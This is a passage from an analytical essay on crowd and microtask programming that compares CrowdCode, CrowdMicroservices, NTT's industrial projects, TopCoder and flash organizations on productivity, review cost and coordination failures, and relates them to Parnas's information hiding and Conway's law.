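|---|---|---|
| Behaviors working at the end, out of 39 | 29.5 | 5.28 |
| Working behaviors per developer-hour | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lines of function code | 275 | 115 |
| Lines of tests | 775 | 0.4 |
| Minutes until a developer's first finished task | 44 | 164 |
| Quality rating, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

With seven times as many people, a crowd got about 5.6 times as many behaviors working, so each member produced about 80% as much as someone working alone. The paper's abstract instead reports a speed-up of 5.76, which doesn't match the paper's own averages. The paper also reports a 25% drop in individual output, which seems to come from dividing the rounded rates of 1.2 and 1.6.

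A loss of 20% is small considering that the crowds also did work the solo programmers could skip. They wrote hundreds of lines of tests, while only one of the 14 solo programmers wrote any. They also reviewed one another's contributions, which took each person an average of 34 minutes. If we leave out those 34 minutes, a crowd member produced about 1.5 working behaviors an hour, almost the same as a solo programmer. This calculation isn't quite fair, since the reviews presumably helped get some of the behaviors working, but it suggests that much of the loss was time spent on checking and that the crowds lost relatively little by dividing the work.

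The time until the first finished task looks like a large advantage for the crowds, but it mostly reflects the size of the task. A crowd member's first contribution was seven lines long on average, including tests, and a solo programmer's was 51. The time until the first line of code differed much less, at 39 minutes against 52. (The paper's summary table has the 44 and 164 minutes the wrong way round, though its text has them right.)

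The short session also favored the crowds. Solo programmers spent about three quarters of it finishing their first item, because they had to set up their tools, find their way around the project and learn how the database worked. In a project of several weeks, that start-up time would hardly matter. The solo programmers also worked through a remote connection to the researchers' laptop, which disabled some of their usual keyboard shortcuts. The crowd members were slowed by unfamiliar software, and would probably have got faster with practice.

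Only 54% of the code that workers submitted remained at the end of the session, because other workers had edited or deleted the rest. Crowd members got 2.3 behaviors working per hour when Aghayi and LaToza counted each contribution as it came in, but only 1.2 per hour when they counted what remained at the end. Workers apparently often broke behaviors that others had already got working.

Four developers who didn't know which group had written the code rated it for clarity, simplicity and consistency. The crowds' code scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two crowd programs and 14 solo ones, a moderate difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The ratings didn't cover correctness, and the hidden tests showed that a quarter of the behaviors were still missing or wrong when the crowds stopped.

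### What the comparison leaves out

This experiment doesn't show how a crowd of seven compares with an ordinary team of seven, which a company organising seven programmers would want to know. Seven times the solo average is 37 behaviors, but seven people would reach that only if they never duplicated or obstructed one another's work. A real team would lose some of that output to discussion, conflicting edits and code review. Individual ability also affects the comparison a great deal, because there were only two crowds and the solo programmers ranged from 0.3 to 3.5 behaviors an hour.

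Nobody counted the design work either. Before the sessions, the researchers had chosen the endpoints and described them in unusual detail, down to particular error messages. Both groups benefited, so this doesn't obviously bias the comparison. But a crowd depends on this preparation more than an ordinary programmer does, because the programmer can work out the details along the way. Aghayi and LaToza mention an industrial project in which two people spent two weeks preparing the work for a crowd of six.

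The crowds were also writing new programs. They didn't have to change code that other people already relied on, or deal with a client who changed the requirements halfway through. Even the project the solo programmers had to learn was tiny by commercial standards. With a large existing program, microtasks might help more, because newcomers would have more to learn without them, or less, because a single function would depend on more code that the worker can't see. Aghayi and LaToza say their results could change in either direction.

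### What the reviews cost

Three of the four studies included reviews, and their figures are detailed enough for a rough estimate of the reviewing effort. In the to-do study, reviews took about 8.5 of the 31.5 hours that people worked (27%). The finished service had 613 lines of code and tests, or 72 lines for each hour of review. In the shop experiment, seven people each spent about 34 minutes reviewing, or four hours in all. The finished program had 1,050 lines, or 265 for each hour of review. The table also includes the drawing program and other measures of reviewing effort.

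| | Drawing program (two crowds) | To-do service | Online shop (average crowd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 16.2 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Final lines, including tests | 3,410 | 613 | 1,050 |
| Final lines per hour of review | 210 | 72 | 265 |
| The same, leaving out tests | 30 | 25 | 69 |
| Minutes of review per hour of other submitted work | 35 | 42 | 25 |
| Reviewed work sent back | about 34% | 31% or 53% | 40% |

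The number of lines reviewed per hour varies so much partly because the crowds wrote very different amounts of test code. Tests are often repetitive and quick to read, so a crowd that writes a lot of them will seem to review quickly. Review time per hour of other work is probably a better measure, since it doesn't depend on line counts. Each hour of writing and testing required 25 to 42 minutes of review by someone else.

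Reviews took a substantial share of the time people spent in these sessions, from 17% to 27%. (The shop paper reports 20%, but 34 minutes out of 205 is 17%.) Fagan's formal inspections could take up to 3% of a project's effort. That figure covers whole projects, whereas the crowds did little besides programming, so the real difference is smaller than these percentages suggest.

These rates understate how fast reviewers read, because they count only the lines that survived to the end, and reviewers also read code that someone later overwrote. In the shop experiment, each crowd must have submitted roughly 1,400 to 1,900 lines, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Its reviewers therefore read roughly 360 to 490 submitted lines an hour, compared with the 265 in the table.

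Reviewers also had to read the same material many times. To judge a change of a few lines, a reviewer had to read the whole function and its tests, and the next reviewer, who might never have seen that function, had to do the same. In the to-do study, the average function was only 17 lines long by the end but had been reviewed 13 times. A single reviewer who waited for the finished functions would have had far less to read.

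However, that reviewer might have found more to fix, because early reviews can stop a misunderstanding before other people build on it. None of the studies compared frequent small reviews with fewer large ones. At most, we can conclude that these systems gave reviewers more to read in total. Nobody knows how much of that reading prevented enough later mistakes to justify the time it took.

The crowds did share out the reviewing. One person reviewing everything in the shop experiment would have needed about four hours, which is longer than the session. Instead, seven people did it between their own programming tasks, at about two minutes per review. They could do this because each review contained what they needed to know, and the software could assign it to almost anyone. Reviewing didn't hold up the project the way it does at a company where a few senior engineers have to approve everything.

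Suppose a coding agent produces 2,000 lines of code and tests in a day. At the crowds' rates of 72 to 265 lines an hour, reviewing them would take 7.5 to 28 hours. Seven reviewers working in parallel could finish in one to four hours, so the team might keep up, but it would still pay for all the hours. This estimate is very rough. Experienced reviewers who know the program might be quicker than strangers and students, and an agent's code might need fewer rounds of correction. But those savings would come from better reviewers or better code, so a team could have them without splitting the work.

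Crowds also supplied their own reviewers. Everyone who wrote code also reviewed other people's code, so each new writer was also a new reviewer. A company that adds another agent gets more code but no more people to review it. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers.

Small, self-contained reviews could help such a firm if people who can't review its code now could do them. These trials provide some support for that. People who had never seen the project, some with only a few months of JavaScript experience, finished their first task within 15 to 45 minutes on average. But nobody checked whether their reviews were right, and a company would need to know that before letting them approve an agent's code.

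## Where did coordination fail when each worker saw one function?

A worker who could see only one function had to guess what a vague phrase in the description meant, which other functions existed, and what the code calling this function required. The client's specification settled many of these points in advance. Where it didn't, workers guessed differently, so even careful work could fail to fit with the rest. The researchers counted some of these clashes but described others only through examples, so we know more about how they arose than about how often they occurred.

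### When two people read one description differently

In CrowdCode, the worker who wrote a function and the worker who wrote its tests sometimes understood the function's description differently, so the tests contradicted the code. Often nobody noticed until both were written and the software ran the tests. Another worker then had to find out whether the code or the tests were right.

In the drawing-program trial, one worker planned a test that would create a rectangle when the previous element was also a rectangle. Another worker reported this as a mistake, because the previous element mattered only for freehand shapes. LaToza and colleagues counted 11 misreadings of the specification in one crowd and 1 in the other. The crowd with 11 also came closer to finishing its program, so its workers may have been better at noticing misreadings. Other misreadings became apparent only when a test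 failed.

Workers could report a problem like this instead of finishing their task, and the software would prompt someone to fix it. The two crowds sent 63 reports. People writing tests sent 43 of them, mostly because they couldn't tell what a planned test was meant to check. One test was supposed to check whether a function recognised an element that was "correctly well-formed", but the plan didn't explain what that meant. People debugging sent another 13, after deciding that the code was right and the test was wrong.

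In the first version of CrowdCode, people writing tests had no way to report a mistake in a function's list of inputs. Some workers in the checkers trial described an input as ordinary text when it should have been one of the client's data types, so the people testing those functions had to write tests with the wrong type. LaToza and colleagues concluded that workers need to be able to correct anything other workers produce.

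CrowdMicroservices avoided contradictions between tests and code by having the same person write both. This saves rework but removes an independent check. Someone who misreads the description, as Alice did in the to-do example, makes the same mistake in the test and the code, so the test passes. It shows only that the code does what its author had in mind. If two people work separately from the description and their results agree, they have probably both understood it.

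The designers knew about this trade-off. LaToza and colleagues had wanted a second person's view in CrowdCode, but their 2018 paper suggested that one worker might instead write a single test together with the code to pass it. CrowdMicroservices did this, which left the reviewer as the only independent reader. The finished to-do service still failed seven of the 34 hidden checks. A separate tester might have caught some of the defects that caused those failures, or might have misread the same lines and caused more rework. No trial compared the two arrangements on the same program.

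### Functions that don't exist, and functions that exist twice

Aghayi and colleagues report that workers in earlier microtask systems sometimes called functions that nobody had written or used data that the client had never defined. Such failures are the easiest to repair because a computer can detect them. CrowdMicroservices let workers run their code before submitting it, so they could find and fix these mistakes themselves.

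Duplicate functions are harder to detect, because both can be correct and pass all their tests. If two workers each write a function to check dates, the problem appears later, when someone changes one without knowing about the other.

To avoid duplicate functions, CrowdCode had workers search for existing ones to reuse. In the checkers trial, workers completed 30 searches but wrote only 20 new descriptions. Perhaps a third of the requests were for functions that already existed, although some descriptions may still have been waiting to be written when the session ended. The search covered only functions that already had a description, so if two people requested the same function at about the same time, both searches would find nothing.

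CrowdMicroservices dropped the search task, but workers could still read the list of functions on the project's front page. The crowd in the to-do trial created only one new function, so the trial can't show whether the list was enough.

Workers also duplicated tests. In CrowdCode, reviewers rated the person who planned a function's tests on how thorough the plan was, but other people had to write the tests. Planners produced long lists, and some of the resulting tests were redundant. Planners could see one another's ideas but not how much the finished tests would overlap, because nobody had written them yet.

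Small groups without these restrictions ran into similar trouble. For *Exploring Coordination Models for Ad Hoc Programming Teams* (2017), Lee, Gouravajhala and colleagues watched four groups of two or three strangers build a small web application that rated how readable a text was. They had an hour, could talk to one another, and got no guidance on how to divide the work. Two groups shared a live editor, while the other two kept separate copies of the code and merged them.

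One pair with separate copies split the job and barely spoke until it was time to merge. One had analysed the text with regular expressions (compact patterns for finding text), and the other had gone through it one character at a time. Both methods worked, but anyone maintaining the application would have to understand two styles of code. Lee and colleagues also found that groups who spoke little could waste time on redundant work.

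A group of three that discussed how to avoid clashes spent 40% of its hour on coordination. The four groups' programs scored between 69 and 75 out of 100, while two people working alone scored 55 and 80, so adding people made no clear difference in such a short session. The groups with a shared editor wrote more consistent code, which suggests that seeing one another's work helps. But only two groups had one, and the raters in the online-shop experiment, who considered consistency among other things, did not find the crowds' code worse than code written by people working alone.

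### When a function needs another input

In an example from LaToza and colleagues, a worker fixing a function that checks whether a shape is valid realises that the check needs another input. Adding the input is quick, but every test and every function that calls this one must then supply it, and the worker can't edit the calling functions.

CrowdCode recorded which functions called which, so when a function changed, it could create a separate update task for each caller and each test, showing the worker what had changed. Early versions also created these tasks when someone edited a function's description. Workers often edited descriptions only to fix a typo or make a sentence clearer, and other people then had to check code that needed no change. This slowed the crowd so much that the 2018 version created update tasks only when a function's name or inputs changed.

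A function's behavior can also change while its name and inputs stay the same. If a worker changes a search function to return an empty list instead of an error when it finds nothing, nobody gets a task to update the functions that call it. LaToza and colleagues relied on tests to catch such changes, but a calling function's tests would catch this one only if they included a search that found nothing. Even then, a stub in CrowdMicroservices could hide the change by still supplying the old result.

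Workers changed an interface only twice in one CrowdCode session and never in the other, so the sessions give little evidence about how well the update tasks work. The programs were small and new, and the client's request didn't change.

CrowdMicroservices had no update tasks. A worker who found that an input was missing could only report it, which stopped work on that function until the client resolved the problem. It makes sense for the client to decide, since changing one function's interface affects others, but the client then has to keep watching the project. Bob, the client with the to-do app, had gone back to his own half of the work by then. The system also had no way to trace the effects through the functions if Bob later changed his mind about what a to-do item should contain. Aghayi and colleagues suggest new kinds of microtask for this but did not build them.

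### What locks can't prevent

Aghayi and LaToza distinguish overlapping edits to the same piece of code from incompatible changes to different pieces. Locks prevent only the overlapping edits. They also don't stop the next worker from breaking finished work in the same function. In the online-shop experiment, people apparently often broke behaviors that others had got working, even though only one person could edit a function at a time.

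Conflicts between functions can also get past the tests. Suppose one worker writes the code that saves to-do items, and gives an item without a due date an empty date field. Another worker writes the code that lists overdue items, and assumes such an item has no date field. The list may be wrong when a user leaves the date blank. But CrowdMicroservices emptied its practice database after every test, so the second worker's test would first have to create some items. Unless it called the first worker's function to do this, it would probably create them in the form the second worker assumed, and both functions would pass their tests.

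A decision about how to store a missing date affects many functions but isn't part of any single one. LaToza and van der Hoek considered letting workers ask about such decisions, with software matching each question to earlier decisions, but they doubted that workers would always realise there was a decision to ask about. For example, a worker writing the function that lists overdue items has no particular reason to wonder how another worker stored a missing date.

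They therefore also proposed a different kind of review, in which someone checks a function against a short list of decisions that apply to it. A reviewer could specialise in one kind of decision, such as how the project stores data, and simple scripts could pick out suspicious functions to inspect. The function's author wouldn't have to notice anything, but someone would still have to write each decision down and work out which functions it affects. LaToza and van der Hoek presented this as an idea for future research and had not tested it.

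### Asking the rest of the crowd

CrowdCode originally gave workers a group chat, and some people in the checkers trial used it to clarify the rules. Most participants thought more communication would have helped. A chat works well enough when everyone is online together, but someone who joins later may have to search hundreds of messages for one decision.

*Ask the Crowd* (LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, 2015) tested a question-and-answer board instead. The board appeared beside the task and worked much like Stack Overflow, the website where programmers answer one another's questions. Anyone could ask, answer, vote, or mark a question as closed. Workers could also link a question to a function, which put the question at the top of the list for the next person working on that function.

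Twenty students and professional programmers used the board while building the logic of a simple spreadsheet. The project stayed open for 30 hours, and each person could come and go, working for up to four hours in total. On average, about two people were online at a time. They posted 26 questions, some about decisions affecting many functions, such as how to handle inserted and deleted cells or which spreadsheet formulas to support, and others about what a particular description meant. A few of the posts were really announcements of conventions that people thought the crowd had already agreed on.

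Every question eventually got an answer, but often too late to help with the task. Other workers answered 25% of the questions within five minutes, 42% within an hour and 85% within ten hours. Tasks lasted at most ten minutes, so more than half of the questions got no answer from anyone else until well after the task had ended. Some workers made the decision themselves and posted it as the answer to their own question. One worker said that difficult tasks left no time to answer other people's questions.

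The board did help some reviewers. One noticed that a test and a function's description conflicted with a decision on the board, and cited that discussion in the review. Without the board, the reviewer would have had little chance of knowing about the decision.

But workers still made conflicting decisions, especially about what a function's description meant. They didn't ask, because they didn't realise that anyone might read it differently. As in the earlier trials, these conflicts appeared when the tests ran, and resolving them often took significant rework. LaToza and colleagues don't say how many conflicts there were, and they had no comparison group without the board, so we can't tell whether the board reduced them.

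Participants suggested several improvements. Four wanted a wiki for terms and definitions. One wanted the system to make people read any new discussion about a function before working on it, and another wanted a project owner who could settle arguments. Some preferred the old chat because it was faster, though they had used it in sessions where everyone was online at once.

LaToza and colleagues concluded that workers need a warning when their work might create a conflict, and an incentive to ask. The warning is difficult to build, because software that could reliably recognise a conflict between two readings of a description would already solve most of the problem. CrowdMicroservices included a similar board, and Aghayi and colleagues mention only two questions from the to-do trial. Perhaps the detailed specification left little to ask about, or perhaps workers again didn't notice they were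 making assumptions.

### When one person checks everything

Collabode, the earlier system in which a programmer wrote out each small job by hand, let workers see and edit the whole project. The programmer who requested the work judged the results. Goldman (2012), in *Software Development with Real-Time Collaborative Editing*, tested this with nine requesters, seven of them students, and 21 programmers hired online. The requesters handed out 45 jobs, and workers finished 60% of them within 15 minutes.

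The requesters thought 71% of the jobs had made acceptable or excellent progress, but they estimated they spent an average of 47% of their time managing workers and reviewing their work. These estimates are rough, and several requesters said they were only starting to learn the system when the session ended. Explaining a job was also a burden, and one requester who already had the data structure and algorithm in mind preferred to write the code rather than explain everything again.

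Outsourcing saved effort when code was easier to check than to write, but requesters could misjudge this from how the code looked. One requester received a regular expression for finding images in a web page and hoped to use it without working out how it functioned. It looked right and resembled an example the requester had found online, but it had the wrong rules for where in the text a match could begin or end. The requester had to take the pattern apart to find the error. Two requesters also puzzled over correct code because its last line returned nothing, before they noticed that it returned the correct answer further up.

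LaToza and colleagues made CrowdCode rely on tests partly because of subtle bugs like the one in the regular expression, but nobody measured how many such bugs Collabode's requesters missed.

Access to the whole project didn't always help, because each worker still had only a small job. One requester said that workers couldn't reorganise the other code that made their job awkward. A worker asked to translate a published algorithm found that it assumed a different data structure from the project's, and gave up after 15 minutes. Some of the stronger programmers said they didn't understand the larger problem they were helping to solve. But one worker pointed out a flaw in the requester's choice of data structure, which someone with access to a single function would have been less likely to find.

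### Who could have noticed each failure?

The table sorts these failures by the first person who could have noticed them. A reviewer here means someone who sees one function, its description and its tests, as in CrowdMicroservices.

| Failure | Who could notice it | What that person needed |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a function that doesn't exist | The worker | A way to run the code |
| A description too vague to follow | The worker | A way to report it |
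| A missing input | The worker | Someone able to update the callers |
| The same misreading in both code and test | The reviewer | A clear description to compare them with |
| A subtle bug within one function | The reviewer | Time to work through the code, or a test that exposes the bug |
| Two functions that do the same job | Someone looking at several pieces | A searchable list of functions |
| A change in behavior that callers depend on | Someone looking at several pieces | The callers' code, or tests that run it without stubs |
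| Incompatible decisions in different functions | Someone looking at several pieces | A record of decisions, or a test of the functions together |

Where a failure falls in this table depends on where the designers drew the boundaries between pieces. In CrowdCode, a function and each of its tests were separate pieces, so someone had to look at more than one piece to notice that they disagreed. CrowdMicroservices put the function and its tests into a single task, so one reviewer could compare both with the description. Larger pieces therefore let a reviewer catch more failures, but each review takes more reading.

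Reviewers can also notice more if they have the right information about other pieces. The reviewer in the spreadsheet trial found a conflict with an earlier decision without reading the whole program, because someone had written that decision down. This works only for decisions that people know they are making. For the rest, someone has to look at or run several functions together, and neither crowd system made this a regular task for its workers. LaToza and colleagues suggested promoting some contributors to look for conflicting design decisions, and Aghayi and colleagues suggested that a senior worker could keep the design consistent, but neither team tried its suggestion.

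## Which work could not be handed out in small pieces?

NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, had an engineer who understood the whole program work alongside the crowd, which the designers of CrowdCode and CrowdMicroservices had only suggested. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito, Iimura and colleagues, 2020) describes the project, which replaced an internal web application for managing the closing of accounts. About 50 people used the old version, which had run for five years, and NTT rebuilt it partly because a licence was expiring. The requirements were unusually clear because a program that did the job already existed.

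Two engineers worked on the replacement full time. In the first week, a requirements engineer set out the data model, the ways people would use the application, and its screens. In the second week, a software engineer began dividing parts of this design into small tasks, each with a short written specification. Six other employees, at a different site, did these tasks when their main projects left them time. NTT also invited a seventh, who never had time to take part. The six needed about two and a half hours to get started, including a half-hour meeting about the method. Two rounds of coding and testing took the remaining five weeks.

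The finished application had 7,948 lines of code and tests. The six part-time workers wrote 2,891 of them, or 36%, and the software engineer wrote the rest.

### What NTT's engineer kept

The software engineer decided which parts to hand out according to how much a person had to know about the project to write them.

| Part of the application | What it does | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen components | Display things such as forms and buttons | The crowd |
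| Controllers | Connect the screens to the user's actions | The software engineer |
| Stores | Hold the data that the screens share | The software engineer |
| Backend functions | Carry out requests, such as updating a checklist | The crowd |
| Persistence code | Reads and writes the database | The software engineer |

According to Saito and colleagues, full-time engineers wrote the controllers, stores and persistence code, which required more knowledge of the data model. The engineers also designed the architecture, set up the database, and did any work that involved navigation between screens or required knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

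Excluding system tests, the crowd wrote about 78% of the backend code but only 26% of the code for the screens. These percentages exaggerate the difference in effort because the engineer's share of the screen code included templates and packages. Still, the crowd's screen components displayed data that someone else's code had to fetch, share and keep up to date.

Workers could build the screen components in any order because the components didn't depend on one another. Some backend functions depended on others, so the software engineer had to manage the order in which the crowd wrote them. Tasks within a single function could also be dependent. For example, the function that saved changes to a checklist had three specifications. One worker had to convert the data and send it to be saved, a second had to reject invalid input, and a third had to raise an error if saving returned nothing. The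 third worker couldn't sensibly write that code without knowing what the saving code returned.

Workers noticed this too. One wrote a test that called a function with no inputs, and the test passed. Another worker then implemented a different specification, which required inputs, and the earlier test failed. The failure was useful because it showed that the two tasks were connected, although the specifications had presented them as separate.

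### The cost of preparing the pieces

The software engineer spent 40 hours on the detailed design, writing function specifications and preparing tasks. That is 48 minutes for each of the 50 tasks. Workers estimated that a backend task took them 20 to 60 minutes, so preparing one took about as long as doing it. The comparison is rough because the 40 hours include some design work that would have been necessary anyway, but exclude the additional specifications the engineer prepared during the first round of coding.

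The engineer found it hard to judge how much detail to include, and to describe complex behavior in text alone. Three of the six workers found some specifications unclear. Workers could skip a task or send the engineer a question, and the engineer copied generally useful answers to a shared wiki.

In an interview, the engineer said he could have done all the tasks himself, and faster than the crowd, because he had designed the project. But the crowd saved him some time, which he used to prepare system tests and the next round of specifications. NTT had started the project to use employees' spare hours, and by that standard it succeeded, but it doesn't show that splitting the work reduced the total effort.

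At the end of each round, the engineer assembled the pieces and tested whether the application met its original requirements. CrowdMicroservices' workflow had no such step. At NTT it took another 40 hours, partly because the project had no automatic system for combining and testing the code. The tests found a few minor defects. Some came from the crowd's code, but others came from the specifications. In those cases, a worker could have written exactly what the specification asked for, and a reviewer who compared the two would have approved it. (Saito and colleagues don't give the number of defects, and their paper contradicts itself on whether the crowd helped to fix them.)

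Kondo, Saito and colleagues interviewed one of the crowd workers and a full-time developer from the project for *Challenges and Future Research Direction for Microtask Programming in Industry* (2022). The developer felt pressure to answer questions at once, since a delay could hold up the work. He was also nervous throughout the project because he alone was responsible for it. The crowd workers couldn't share that responsibility because they had no overview of the program. Two interviews are very little evidence, but the complaint fits how NTT had organised the work.

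### Two more company projects

Later projects at two other companies handed out a larger share of the code. *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask of programming?* (Saito, Iimura and colleagues, 2024) describes one project that built an application with maps and route recommendations for a bus company, and another that built a chat bot to send reminders of scheduled events. In both projects, full-time staff designed the system and wrote the small specifications. The part-time workers had no contact with one another and could ask the staff questions only in writing.

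| | Accounts application | Bus company application | Chat bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Part-time workers | 6 employees | 8 freelancers | 9 employees |
| Small specifications | 50 | 41 | 31 |
| Lines written by part-time workers | 2,891 of 7,948 (36%) | 3,184 of 5,715 (56%) | 890 of 1,247 (71%) |
| Completed tasks that reviewers rejected | 16 of 66 | 16 of 51 | 0 of 31 |

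The crowd wrote its largest share of the code in the smallest program, the chat bot. The chat bot had no screens of its own, and each specification covered one method (a function belonging to a larger unit of code). Three projects are too few to establish a trend, and the workers differed in experience and pay. Full-time staff still wrote 29% of the chat bot's code, and Saito and colleagues state that microtask programming can't produce all the code of a system.

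The chat bot's perfect acceptance rate is less impressive than it looks. Workers cancelled 27 tasks they had started, almost as many as they finished, so they may have given up on the ones they would have got wrong. The reviewers may also have been lenient. The study has no data that would distinguish between these explanations.

About 80% of coding tasks in these two projects took less than two hours. The average was 31 minutes for backend tasks in the bus application, 83 minutes for its screen tasks, and 74 minutes for the chat bot. These tasks took much longer than the four minutes typical of the to-do trial, even though the workers were professionals, most with over ten years of experience, and worked from written specifications.

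Some workers liked not having to know anything beyond their own task, but others said it made their work worse. One employee would have tested the code with more realistic inputs if someone had explained what the application was for. A freelancer couldn't suggest improvements without knowing how the whole system worked. Neither problem would cause a task to be rejected, because the worker had done everything the specification required.

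### TopCoder and the client's side of the bill

TopCoder sells crowd programming and hands out larger pieces of work, each as a contest among developers for the best solution. *TopCoder (A)* (Lakhani, Garvin and Lonstein, 2010) describes a community of over 225,000 developers who wrote software modules for more than 40 clients. Membership later passed a million, although fewer than 0.5% of members were active developers, according to keynote slides published by the conference organiser INSTICC (2022).

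According to the blog Innovation Insights, most organisations get a better result for a sixth of the cost, and TopCoder finds a solution in 90% of cases. The blog doesn't explain how either figure was measured.

One client, however, found a program hard to divide even though it had 128 panels, the separate displays through which people used it. *Two's company, three's a crowd* (Stol and Fitzgerald, 2014) describes this client, a multinational company with about 50,000 employees, which it calls Tech Platform Inc. The company used TopCoder to turn this stand-alone program for its field engineers into a web application.

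The project cost much more than the company had expected. Its employees had to write detailed specifications and answer contestants' questions, and both took far more effort than planned. Running the contests, reviewing the entries and resolving quality problems also took a long time. Problems were discovered late in the project, when they are usually more expensive to fix.

The work was also difficult to integrate because the company had to fit the results of a fixed sequence into a project that was still changing. The company normally developed software in short rounds, adjusting its plans as it went, but TopCoder's contests required a finished specification first, then design, coding and testing in sequence. Stol and Fitzgerald concluded that crowdsourcing suited simpler tasks that didn't depend on other work.

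Both accounts of the cost could be true. A contest may be cheap if the client counts only the prize and TopCoder's fee. The client's own time is harder to see on a bill, and it grows with every decision the client has to explain in the specification. A case study of one project can't show what a typical client saves, but it shows that the client spends time that a comparison of prices would miss.

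### When the plan changes during the work

Detailed specifications are most useful when people already know what they want to build, as NTT did when it was replacing a program that had run for five years. But many clients discover what they want only after seeing an early version, and by then the crowd may have finished dozens of tasks based on the old plan.

Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) at Stanford University ran into this problem while trying to organise online experts. Their paper, *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, proposed linking experts' tasks in a chain. To turn a rough sketch into a working prototype, a designer would draw the screens, another expert would criticise them, the designer would revise them, and a developer would build them. Each task had specified inputs and outputs, and one person was responsible for finishing it. These flash teams completed design,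 teaching and animation projects in half the working time of teams that managed themselves.

The person requesting the work could pause a flash team and adjust its plan, but the method relied on knowing the steps beforehand. When the researchers later tried it on more open-ended projects, which nobody could fully divide in advance, the teams "kept failing", according to *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017).

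In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018), Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein found the same difficulty in a closer study of six such crowd teams, whose 22 workers were developing web software. The fixed workflow helped the workers coordinate, but it often stopped them from changing the plan when the work called for it. The researchers argued that this was a basic limit of fixed workflows, since complex work always requires some changes along the way. Six teams can't prove that no workflow would ever be good enough. But the workers in this study couldn't change the plan once they had learned something new, and a better plan wouldn't have solved that problem.

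Valentine and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed plan with a hierarchy of workers, team leads and an overall leader, which they called a flash organization. Anyone in it could propose a change by editing a copy of the current plan, much as a programmer opens a pull request, and the person one level up accepted or rejected it. People could propose adding a task, hiring someone, reorganising a team or revising what a task had to deliver.

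They tested this on three projects, each with a six-week deadline and a leader from outside the research group. The projects produced an application for ambulance crews to report injuries to hospitals, a storytelling card game with its own app, and a web portal for planning business workshops. Altogether, 93 crowd workers spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks and wrote 52,000 lines of code. Expert reviewers found all three results acceptable. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that this way of working is possible but not that it is better than an ordinary company's.

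The plans changed 566 times. When people tried the ambulance application, for example, they found that it didn't suit the most serious injuries. The leader sketched a new design, and the team leads turned it into 15 more tasks for designers, programmers and testers. In the workshop project, the programmers started with plain HTML, the basic language of web pages, then switched to a framework called AngularJS to support the interactions the leader wanted. The switch led to a series of changes in the work on the screens.

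Most of these changes came from people responsible for more than one task. Team leads made 68% of them, overall leaders about 22% and ordinary workers about 9%. (The paper's text gives the last two figures the other way round, but its breakdown by project implies that this is a mistake.) In the ambulance project, ordinary workers made none of the 335 changes. They may have lacked good ideas or confidence, or they may not have seen how their task affected the others.

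Flash organizations could handle changing goals by giving up the fixed plan, the tiny tasks and the isolation that had made microtasks easy to hand to strangers. Some workers, however, wanted their leaders to plan more carefully and change less. When the work came down to small bug fixes, people stopped updating the plan and coordinated directly. The tasks were also much larger than microtasks, taking a median of about three hours.

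### Dividing a program by what might change

An idea much older than crowd programming explains many of these results. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how to divide a program into modules, meaning parts that different people can work on separately. Parnas compared two ways of dividing the same small program.

The program makes a keyword index. It reads lines of text, such as book titles. For each word in a line, it makes a version of the line that starts with that word and moves any earlier words to the end. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order. *War and Peace* appears three times, as "War and Peace", "and Peace War" and "Peace War and", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

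Parnas thought most programmers would divide this program by the steps it carries out. One module reads the lines into memory, a second makes the shifted versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. All the modules work directly on the same stored data, so everyone who writes one has to know exactly how the data is laid out in memory.

Parnas's alternative adds a module that only stores lines. When the code that makes shifted versions needs the third letter of a certain word, it calls the storage module to get it, so it doesn't depend on where the letter is in memory. Similarly, the printing code calls the sorting module to get the next line and doesn't depend on when the sorting takes place. Each module hides a decision, meaning that no code outside the module depends on what its author decided.

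Both versions can produce the same index using the same methods. They differ in how much of the program someone has to edit when a decision changes.

| Decision that changes | Modules to edit if divided by steps | Modules to edit if divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Reading | Reading |
| Whether to keep all the lines in memory | All of them | Line storage |
| How to pack letters into memory | All of them | Line storage |
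| Whether to store the shifted lines or just note where each one starts | Shifting, sorting and printing | Shifting |
| Whether to sort everything at once or as needed | Sorting and printing | Sorting |

Parnas concluded that a designer should start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each one a module that hides it from the others. He reasoned from a comparison of two designs for a program that one good programmer could write in a week or two, and didn't measure real changes to a large system. He acknowledged that the second design, which hid decisions this way, could run more slowly if its modules called one another inefficiently. The argument has nevertheless held up well, and programmers still call the principle information hiding.

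It also explains why NTT's engineer kept the parts that required understanding difficult decisions, such as the persistence code. That code hides how the application stores its data. Whoever writes it needs to know all those details, but the people writing backend functions could do without most of them.

The to-do service in the CrowdMicroservices trial was only partly divided in this way. Its ready-made storage commands hid the database from the crowd, but not the format of a to-do item. The functions that created, changed and fetched items all depended on that format, just as Parnas's step-by-step modules all depended on how the program stored its lines, so two workers could make incompatible assumptions about a missing date. With a single function that checked whether an item had a date, everyone else could have ignored how the service recorded this.

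### Who has to talk to whom

Conway (1968) concluded in *How Do Committees Invent?* that an organisation is bound to produce designs that copy its own communication structure. Two people writing parts that have to connect must agree on how they will connect. If they can't talk to each other, somebody else has to settle it for them, or the parts won't fit. In one of his examples, eight people had to write two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Five people worked on the first compiler, which ran in five stages, and three worked on the second, which ran in three.

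Conway argued mostly from anecdotes like this one, and the pattern surely has exceptions, but it describes NTT's arrangement well. The crowd workers had little contact with one another, so the software engineer had to decide how nearly all their pieces would connect. This explains why the specifications took so long and why the full-time developer felt responsible for everything. Handing out more pieces would have given the engineer more connections to work out.

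When the work is assigned also matters, because the boundaries between people then become boundaries in the program, and moving them means reorganising the people. Conway observed that the first design is almost never the best one, so an organisation needs to be able to change its structure along with its design. The flash organizations could do that. When the ambulance team realised that its application needed a server to handle the data, the leader hired three people to build one. In CrowdMicroservices, a worker who found that a function lacked an input could only report it and wait for the client.

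### A test for whether a piece is separable

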